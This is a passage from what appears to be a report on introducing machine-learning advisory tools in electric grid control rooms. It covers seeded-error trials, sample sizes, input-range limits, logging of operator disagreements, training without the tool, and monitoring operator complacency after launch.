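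Trainers should not announce that the advisory will be wrong, since operators would then check it more carefully than usual. Trainers could fairly tell operators that any scenario may include faults in instruments, software or communications, as real shifts do, and explain every seeded error afterwards. In the debriefing, trainers should also find out why an operator accepted a wrong recommendation, since the remedy depends on the reason.

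### Removing the advisory during an event

The trial should include failures in which the advisory disappears from the screen and failures in which it freezes with its last recommendation still showing. After it disappears, trainers can time how long the crew takes to solve the next problem. After it freezes, they should also time how long it takes anyone to notice.

Crews that lose the tool partway through a test must be compared with crews that never had it. Suppose the advisory stops 20 minutes into a storm, and crews then take 9 minutes to deal with the next overload. If crews working without the tool from the start take 8 minutes at the same point, depending on it has added only one minute. If they take 4, it has added five, which may be too long when a line is close to tripping.

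PNNL's hardest scenario came close to such a test, because the contingency-analysis program could not find a solution. The participant dealt with the danger both with and without ACAT. But the contingency-analysis program was unavailable from the start, so the participant never had to rebuild an understanding of the network halfway through.

To measure that understanding, trainers can use SAGAT pauses in some scenarios to ask about parts of the network that the advisory did not mention. If the advisory has been recommending changes near Renton, they could ask which substation elsewhere has the lowest voltage, or which line is out for maintenance. In the chemical plant, the AI group opened fewer process diagrams. They may have solved the problem sooner and needed fewer, or they may have stopped watching the rest of the plant, and only questions like these could have shown which.

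The pauses should come in different scenarios from the seeded errors, so that the questions do not give those errors away.

### How many errors and operators

If operators catch all 30 seeded errors in a test, their true miss rate could still be almost 10%, at 95% confidence. If they miss a share p of such errors, and each miss is independent of the others, the chance of no misses in 30 is (1 − p)³⁰. At a miss rate of 5%, that chance is 21%, so a perfect score would not be surprising. The chance falls to 5% when the miss rate reaches 9.5%.

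For any number n of errors without a miss, the limit is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which is close to 3 divided by n when n is large. Bringing the limit down to 5% takes 59 errors without a miss, and 1% takes 299. A single miss in 30 raises the limit from 9.5% to about 15%.

Repeated trials on the same people support a weaker conclusion than this, because an operator who catches one error will probably catch the next. A common correction divides the total number of errors by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of errors each operator faces and ρ is the correlation between one operator's results. The table assumes a correlation of 0.3 and that operators missed none of the 30 errors.

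| Operators | Errors each | Equivalent independent errors | Miss rate still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | 30 | 9.5% |
| 10 | 3 | 19 | 15% |
| 5 | 6 | 12 | 22% |
| 1 | 30 | 3 | 62% |

The correction is approximate, and the utility has to assume a value for the correlation because a trial without misses provides no data for estimating it. If each operator either caught every error or missed every one, five operators would provide only five independent observations, and the miss rate could be as high as 45%.

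Testing operators in crews makes the problem worse because it gives fewer results. A control room with six rotating crews of three has 18 operators. If each operator is tested alone on one error and catches it, the upper limit on the miss rate is 15%. If they are tested as crews, which is how they would work in a real storm, there are only six results, and the limit is 39% even if every crew catches the error. It would take 29 crews without a miss to bring the limit below 10%.

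Adding more errors to each session would not solve this, because operators who keep finding errors become more suspicious. If an assistant is normally wrong 1% of the time, observing 30 errors requires 3,000 recommendations, or 150 shifts at 20 recommendations each. Utilities considering the same tool would do better to run the same scenarios and pool their results. Because their displays and training differ, they should also publish each utility's results separately.

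Measuring time saved also takes more people than most control rooms have. The course-advising experiment had six conditions and needed 158 participants for an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. Having each operator work both with and without the advisory reduces the number. For the same 80% chance, the usual approximation is

n = 7.85 × (s ÷ d)²

where d is the difference to detect and s is the standard deviation of the differences between each operator's two times. If s is 4 minutes and the utility wants to detect a saving of 2 minutes, n is about 31, or 34 after a correction for small samples. With separate groups and a standard deviation of 6 minutes among operators, it would need about 142 people in each group. The 18 operators in one control room could reliably detect only a saving of about 2.8 minutes.

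A small trial can still show a utility that an advisory tool is not ready. Six crews can reveal that a recommendation is confusing, and if three of them miss the same deliberately inserted error, the utility has good reason to delay the tool. Good results from so few crews cannot show that the tool is safe. Before the first session, the utility should write down which results would stop the project, so that nobody can explain them away afterwards.

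### What months of use could change

An operator who works 180 shifts a year and receives 20 recommendations per shift will see 3,600 in a year. A two-day trial with 40 recommendations covers about 1% of that. Suppose operators check 95% of the advice at first, and this share shrinks by 2% of its value every week. Over two days it would drop by about half a percentage point, which is too little for the trial to detect. After a year, operators would be checking about a third of the advice.

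Operators also behave differently when they know something will go wrong and trainers are watching them. On an ordinary night shift, most hours pass without an emergency and nobody is scoring the operator. A longer simulation would capture some of that boredom, but a utility cannot take its crews off shift for months.

The tool and the network will change too. The supplier may update the model, and new power plants may produce flows unlike those in the trial. After a major update, the utility should rerun its saved cases and repeat the seeded-error test with operators. Some of the errors will need to be new to all the operators, because crews talk about the memorable ones.

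Loss of skill would probably take longest to appear. Operators in a trial today learned to analyze contingencies without the advisory tool, and they use that knowledge whenever they check its advice. Even a perfect result from them would be weak evidence about operators who train with the tool from their first day and have never had to find a remedy on their own.

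## Introducing an advisory tool and checking that operators still monitor it

An operator who has seen 40 recommendations in a trial will see another 40 in the first two shifts after launch, without a trainer watching. The main official guidance for the period after launch is NERC's November 2024 white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time operations. It describes several modes of sharing the work between people and software. An ML advisory tool belongs to the mode where a person approves each action, and NERC holds that the operator has the final say.

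NERC also explains how that final say can become a formality. An operator starts by verifying each recommendation, finds that nearly all are right, and ends up accepting them without checking. This agrees with the experiments on complacency but isn't further evidence, because the paper is guidance and reports no experiment with operators.

NERC's survey for the paper drew 47 responses. Load forecasting was the most advanced use of machine learning, and generating switching orders was the least. Respondents split 53% to 47% on whether they would know when a tool gave a bad answer, which is 25 people to 22 if everyone answered. With so few responses, the majority could easily have gone the other way. Either result would be a concern, because the operator's final say offers little protection if close to half of control rooms would not notice a bad answer.

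### Where the tools are in use

Most of the tools in daily use still have no direct role in switching. In August 2025, ERCOT listed two current uses of machine learning: forecasting the charge in batteries and the demand of large flexible customers, and detecting unusual market prices. National Grid's project in the northeastern United States will begin with siting small generators and batteries, planning for extreme weather and mapping outages, according to a press release from its supplier, Air Space Intelligence (2026).

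The California Independent System Operator, which runs most of that state's grid, has gone further and uses AI in its outage management system. OATI, a software supplier, claims that work on outages that used to take six hours now takes 15 minutes or less. The claim comes from an advertisement for OATI's own conference, which gives no count of the errors that staff found in six hours and might miss in 15 minutes. DISTRIBUTECH's *Here, at last*, a notice for a February 2026 conference session on the California project, describes earlier market-ready uses of AI as easy ones, such as chatbots.

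Larson (2026) reports in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* that the US Department of Energy is funding tools that would support operators in real time. According to AZoM's *PNNL Utilizes Neuro-Symbolic AI to Manage Rapid Data Center Loads*, PNNL and Amazon Web Services plan to test other tools in PNNL's simulated control room. These combine machine learning with programmed knowledge of physics, partly to reduce the errors that language models make. One of the researchers says the aim is to support human oversight without giving operators too much information. If PNNL measures whether the tools achieve this with working operators, it will fill a large gap in the evidence.

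NERC's most prominent recent statement about AI is a May 2026 alert, issued at its highest level, about data centers, whose sudden changes in demand can disturb the grid (SAN, *Officials issue their highest alert yet on data centers’ electricity demand*). The alert does not cover AI advice to operators, and that was not the purpose of FERC's technical conference in the summer of 2026, which concerned better software for markets and planning.

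NERC has, however, joined PJM and more than 20 other organizations in SAFERai.power, an EPRI initiative to assess AI tools before utilities use them in operations. According to T&D World's *EPRI Launches AI Risk Assessment Initiative for Electric Utilities*, the initiative is supposed to produce a framework of failure modes, levels of autonomy and guardrails, templates in which suppliers and utilities document a tool's risks, and an open-source assessment toolkit. Until those exist, each utility has to write its own rules.

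### What the tool may advise on

A utility should begin with advice whose errors are noticed quickly and do little harm before then. Switching orders are a poor first choice. They specify which equipment field crews open, close and ground, and one wrong step can leave a line live when the people working on it believe it is dead. This danger may be one reason switching orders came last in NERC's survey.

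| Advice | How an error would come to light | At launch |
|---|---|---|
| Demand in the next hour | Measured demand an hour later | Show it beside the existing forecast |
| A generator change to relieve an overload | A power-flow check beforehand, and the line's flow afterwards | Recommend it, with the calculated result |
| Which customers to disconnect | A contingency study of the whole plan | Calculate it only when an operator asks |
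| A switching order | Possibly not until a crew is at the equipment | Leave it to people |

*Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (Walter, Cabezas and colleagues, 2024) describes an attempt to automate the reading of outage tickets. PJM's staff read these by hand to find out whether new equipment is about to go live, and the work is slow and prone to error. One algorithm balanced false alarms and misses reasonably well, but each company's tickets needed different preparation, and PJM likewise decided to leave the judgment to people.

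A second PJM tool plans which customers to disconnect when several lines are in danger at once. In the June 2022 storm in Ohio described earlier, American Electric Power had 16 transmission outages, and the plan had to deal with 10 contingencies. The tool passed its tests, but staff at PJM thought an operator would still have to verify a plan before issuing it. To do that, the operator would run the plan through contingency analysis. The utility should write that step into the procedure, because otherwise operators will soon approve plans without checking them.

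Advice should also lead to an action. Walter and colleagues describe software that showed demand anomalies as a storm crossed PJM's area. It worked, but it didn't indicate what to do about the anomalies, and PJM ended the project. In a control room, such a display would have given operators more to monitor during a storm.

POWER Magazine's *Empowering the Grid* recommends trying new tools first on a digital twin, a model of the network with no connection to the real one. The utility can then run the tool on live data for a few months with its output hidden from operators. This trial shows how often the tool is wrong and how many recommendations it makes per shift, before anyone relies on it. The trial also records how operators handle the same problems unaided.

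### When it must stay silent

NERC's advice on input ranges addresses a weakness of machine-learning models, which produce an output for any input they are given. The developers record the range of each input in the training data, and the software withholds advice when the network is outside it. However, the more inputs a tool uses, the more often it will withhold advice. Suppose a tool uses 40 inputs, and each is outside its usual range 1% of the time. If the inputs varied independently, at least one would be out of range 33% of the time (1 − 0.99⁴⁰), and the tool would give no advice during those periods. Widening the ranges until each input is outside only 0.1% of the time would reduce this to 4%. Real inputs move together, so the periods without advice would be fewer but would cluster in storms.

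Checking each variable's range separately can also miss important combinations that are absent from the training data. If the training data include demand up to 50 gigawatts and up to six lines out of service, a state with 48 gigawatts of demand and six lines out passes both checks, even if the two never occurred together. The software therefore has to check combinations too, for example by measuring how far the current state is from the nearest training case.

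Even that may not catch a change in how people use electricity. Weekday peak demand in PJM's area fell by an average of 10.4% between March and May 2020, during the Covid restrictions. Most of the lower values were probably well within the range of earlier years, but a model that had learned how demand depends on the day and the weather would have forecast too much. Walter and colleagues call this kind of decline in accuracy model degradation and say it is hard to know when it is bad enough to need action. A utility can make that easier by choosing a limit in advance. For example, the tool could stop giving advice if its forecast error is 50% above its trial average for five days running, and resume only after an engineer has checked it.

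An empty advice panel could mean that the tool found nothing wrong, has withheld its advice or has stopped, so the screen has to show which. In 2003, FirstEnergy's operators mistook an absence of alarms for a quiet network. The panel should state "no action recommended at 14:05" or "advice withheld: wind data 20 minutes old", and the operator should know which procedure to use when advice is withheld.

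### How it shows doubt

NERC wants tools to explain their output. ERCOT observes that power-system experts hesitate to trust recommendations they cannot understand, and it describes several ways to explain a model. One, called SHAP, divides a prediction among its inputs. Suppose a tool predicts that a line will reach 82% of its limit, when its average prediction is 60%. SHAP might show that high demand added 14 points to the prediction, another line's outage added 12, and strong wind subtracted 4. A counterfactual explanation shows the operator what would change the tool's recommendation, for instance that it would recommend nothing if wind output were 50 megawatts higher.

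The counterfactual is probably more useful to an operator because it gives them one measurement to check. If wind output has just risen by 80 megawatts, the advice is out of date. The SHAP figures are more useful to the engineer who has to find out why the tool keeps overestimating the same line.

However, both methods explain only how the model reached its prediction. If the tool has the wrong position for a breaker, SHAP will still divide the wrong prediction among the inputs, and the explanation will look as credible as any other. ERCOT suggests that explanations let people verify and validate a model's output, but they can reveal only mistakes that show in the inputs or in the weight the model gives them. An explanation therefore cannot replace the power-flow check and the conflicting measurements. When those disagree with the tool, the screen should show the disagreement before the recommendation.

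Operators who move between desks need an advisory tool to express uncertainty the same way at each one. Fallon found that rotating between stations made alarms harder to manage, and suggests uniform terminology and help files linked to each alarm. Both would also suit an advisory tool. If "low confidence" means a 60% chance of being right at one desk and 90% at another, an operator who learns how far to trust the label at one desk will misjudge it at the other.

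### How to log a disagreement

An expert quoted in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) claims that most utilities "could not reconstruct what an AI system read, what it did and why". Wilden reports that outputs nobody can audit are holding back wider use. Such outputs also make it impossible to settle whether the operator or the tool was right when the two differ.

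For each recommendation, the log should record the input data, the model version, the exact text on the screen, when it appeared and when the operator responded. If the tool uses a language model, the log also has to include the instructions and documents the model received. The operator should only have to accept, reject or modify the recommendation and, when rejecting or modifying it, choose from a few reasons such as "data wrong", "cannot be done in time" or "better option". Free comments can wait until the network is quiet.

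Accepting the tool's advice should take about as much effort as rejecting it. If accepting takes one click and rejecting requires a written justification, operators will agree with the tool to save time during a storm. For the same reason, a supervisor should not ask an operator to defend a rejection that turned out to be wrong unless the supervisor asks about acceptances equally often. Questioning only rejections would undermine NERC's principle that the operator has the final say.

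When an operator disagrees with the tool's advice, an engineer reruns the saved case and tells the operator whether the advice or the operator's judgment was right, preferably within a week. Some disagreements will turn out to be about aims. The tool may recommend the cheapest generator while the operator prefers one that starts reliably in the cold, even though either would relieve the overload. The utility then has to decide whether lower cost or reliable starting matters more, and change either the tool or its instructions to operators.

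A utility should tell neighboring control rooms about the tool before launch, because they may have to respond to unfamiliar actions. RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* describes thousands of simulations in which researchers gave AI to more and more of the operators of a modeled grid. Once enough operators had it, the performance of the whole grid began to decline. Operators with AI chose from a much wider range of actions, and those without it struggled to make sense of the results. The operators were simulated, so the finding is a reason for caution but cannot predict how many control rooms would have to adopt AI before a real grid's performance declined. It still suggests that a utility should begin by letting its tool recommend only actions its neighbors already know.

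### Training with the tool and without it

NERC recommends training, and PNNL has begun to work out its content. Fallon describes AI literacy training for people without a technical background in AI. Its example modules cover basic definitions and how to evaluate a model's performance, the quality of its data and its robustness (whether it still works when conditions change). The training can be general or specific to one tool.

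In the version for a particular tool, operators study a sample of the data its developers trained it on. They compare and sort cases the model classified correctly and incorrectly, and write down what distinguishes them. The sample includes typical examples, false positives and "near neighbors", presumably cases that closely resemble one another. For a tool that separates real line trips from faulty readings, a typical example might be a breaker that opens as the flow falls to zero. A false positive might be a failed communication link that sets every reading from a substation to zero, which the tool reports as several trips. Its near neighbor would be a real loss of the whole substation. An operator who has compared the two knows to check the readings from the far ends of the lines before accepting the tool's report.

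This is a better idea than a lecture on trust, because operators learn where the tool goes wrong and what the error looks like. It has two weaknesses that a utility can fix. A model usually does better on its training data than on new data, so operators who see only cases from the training data may trust the tool too much. The sample should also include cases from the hidden period before launch. And if half the examples in the lesson are errors, operators may expect errors half the time, so the trainer should state the real rate. Fallon reports no results yet, so we don't know whether operators who take the course catch more wrong advice.

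Operators also have to keep practicing without the tool. New York State's audit of utilities' use of AI found a risk in "growing dependency", according to a headline in Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*. One way to limit this dependency is to switch the tool off at one desk for one shift in ten. An operator who works 180 shifts a year would then have 18 without it, enough to stay familiar with the ordinary screens. The utility should choose days with good weather and keep the tool available to the supervisor. Calm days don't prepare operators to manage a storm without the tool, so each crew needs to practice that in the simulator at least once or twice a year.

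Evaluators can also use the unaided shifts to track operators' skill. If operators take 6 minutes to deal with an overload without the tool in the first month and 9 minutes a year later, for problems of similar difficulty, they have probably lost some skill.

### Why a 98% acceptance rate reveals so little

After launch, the easiest figure to collect is the share of recommendations that operators accept. Suppose it is 98% after 1,000 recommendations, which one desk would receive in 25 days at 20 a shift and two shifts a day. A supplier might present this as proof of a good tool. Here are three invented control rooms that would all report it:

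| | Good tool, attentive crew | Good tool, inattentive crew | Poor tool, inattentive crew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations | 980 | 980 | 900 |
| Accepted | 980 | 960 | 880 |
| Wrong recommendations | 20 | 20 | 100 |
| Accepted | 0 | 20 | 100 |
| **Acceptance rate** | **98%** | **98%** | **98%** |

The first crew caught every error. The second caught none and turned down 20 good recommendations, perhaps because it was busy or preferred a familiar generator. The third also caught none, and carried out 100 wrong actions. Knowing how accurate the tool is would not separate the first two crews, because the overall rate is

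A = a × r + (1 − a) × w

where a is the share of advice that is right, r the share of right advice that operators accept, and w the share of wrong advice that they accept. With A and a both at 98%, r = 100% and w = 0 fits the data, and so does r = 98% and w = 100%. When a is close to 1, w hardly affects the total, although it is the number that matters most for safety.

The utility therefore has to measure acceptance separately for right and wrong advice. Engineers can judge whether advice was right by rerunning the saved case with corrected data. They should not judge it by what happened afterwards, since a wrong action on a mild day usually does no visible harm. At 15 minutes a case, reviewing all 1,000 would take 250 hours. Reviewing a random sample of 50 would take about 12 hours, but there is roughly a 36% chance that the sample would contain no wrong recommendations.

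It is much better to begin with the 20 rejections, which take five hours to review. In the first control room all 20 concern wrong advice, and in the other two none do. However, counting rejections doesn't show how many errors a crew accepted, so a crew that caught 8 errors might have missed 2 or 50. Engineers can look for missed errors by reviewing accepted advice that conflicted with a later measurement or the independent power-flow check. They can also review a small random sample of accepted advice, in case the checks share the tool's mistakes.

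### What else to watch

The time an operator takes to accept advice can be measured for every recommendation. If reading a recommendation takes at least 15 seconds and a third of acceptances come within 5 seconds, operators are accepting advice they haven't read. Longer times are harder to interpret, because an operator may have been on the telephone. A falling average is also ambiguous, because people get faster at checking. Comparing familiar advice with unusual advice helps. Suppose operators at first take 60 seconds over familiar advice and 150 over unusual advice, and six months later take 20 over both. They may have learned to check familiar advice quickly, but that wouldn't explain why unusual advice no longer takes longer. The display log can show whether they still open the substation page.

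Locking the accept button for 30 seconds would remove the suspiciously short response times from the log without making operators check the advice. It would also delay action when a line is overloading.

Real errors are too rare to show how well each crew catches them, so the utility has to keep planting errors in simulator sessions, as in the trial. It should never plant them in the live control room. Suppose 18 operators each face two planted errors in spring and two in autumn, and misses rise from 4 of 36 to 12 of 36. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in 20, or somewhat more often because the same people are tested repeatedly. The increase would justify looking for a cause, but not grading individual operators.

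The tool will also go down occasionally, for updates or because a data link fails. A supervisor can use each outage to check what operators know. If the network is quiet, the supervisor can ask within a few minutes which failure would be worst now and which of today's generator changes are keeping a line within its limit, then compare the answers with the saved case. The supervisor should not ask during a storm, but can note afterwards how long the crew took to start the manual procedure.

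| Measure | Worrying change | What to rule out first |
|---|---|---|
| Share of wrong advice accepted | It rises from one quarter to the next | The tool's errors have become harder to see |
| Time before accepting | It falls most for unusual advice | A new screen has made checking quicker |
| Seeded errors missed | More misses than in the last session | The new errors are more difficult |
| Answers during an outage of the tool | Worse than before launch | The network was in an unusual state |

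Somebody has to read these figures, and PJM's experience shows how easily this work is neglected. PJM built dashboards to find unusual bids in one of its markets, but relied on volunteers to watch them. The market data changed, the charts stopped working properly, and PJM had no agreed procedure for handling an unusual bid. In another PJM project, volunteers built a model that forecast some power exchanges with neighboring networks exceptionally well, but PJM had to abandon the model because it had no dedicated staff to evaluate and maintain it.

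A utility should therefore name the person who reviews the measures each month, give that person time to do it, and decide in advance what action to take on each warning. If operators begin to miss seeded errors in one kind of advice, the reviewer might withdraw only that kind while the designers make the evidence for it easier to see. The reviewer also needs the authority to switch off the whole tool without asking the manager who bought it.
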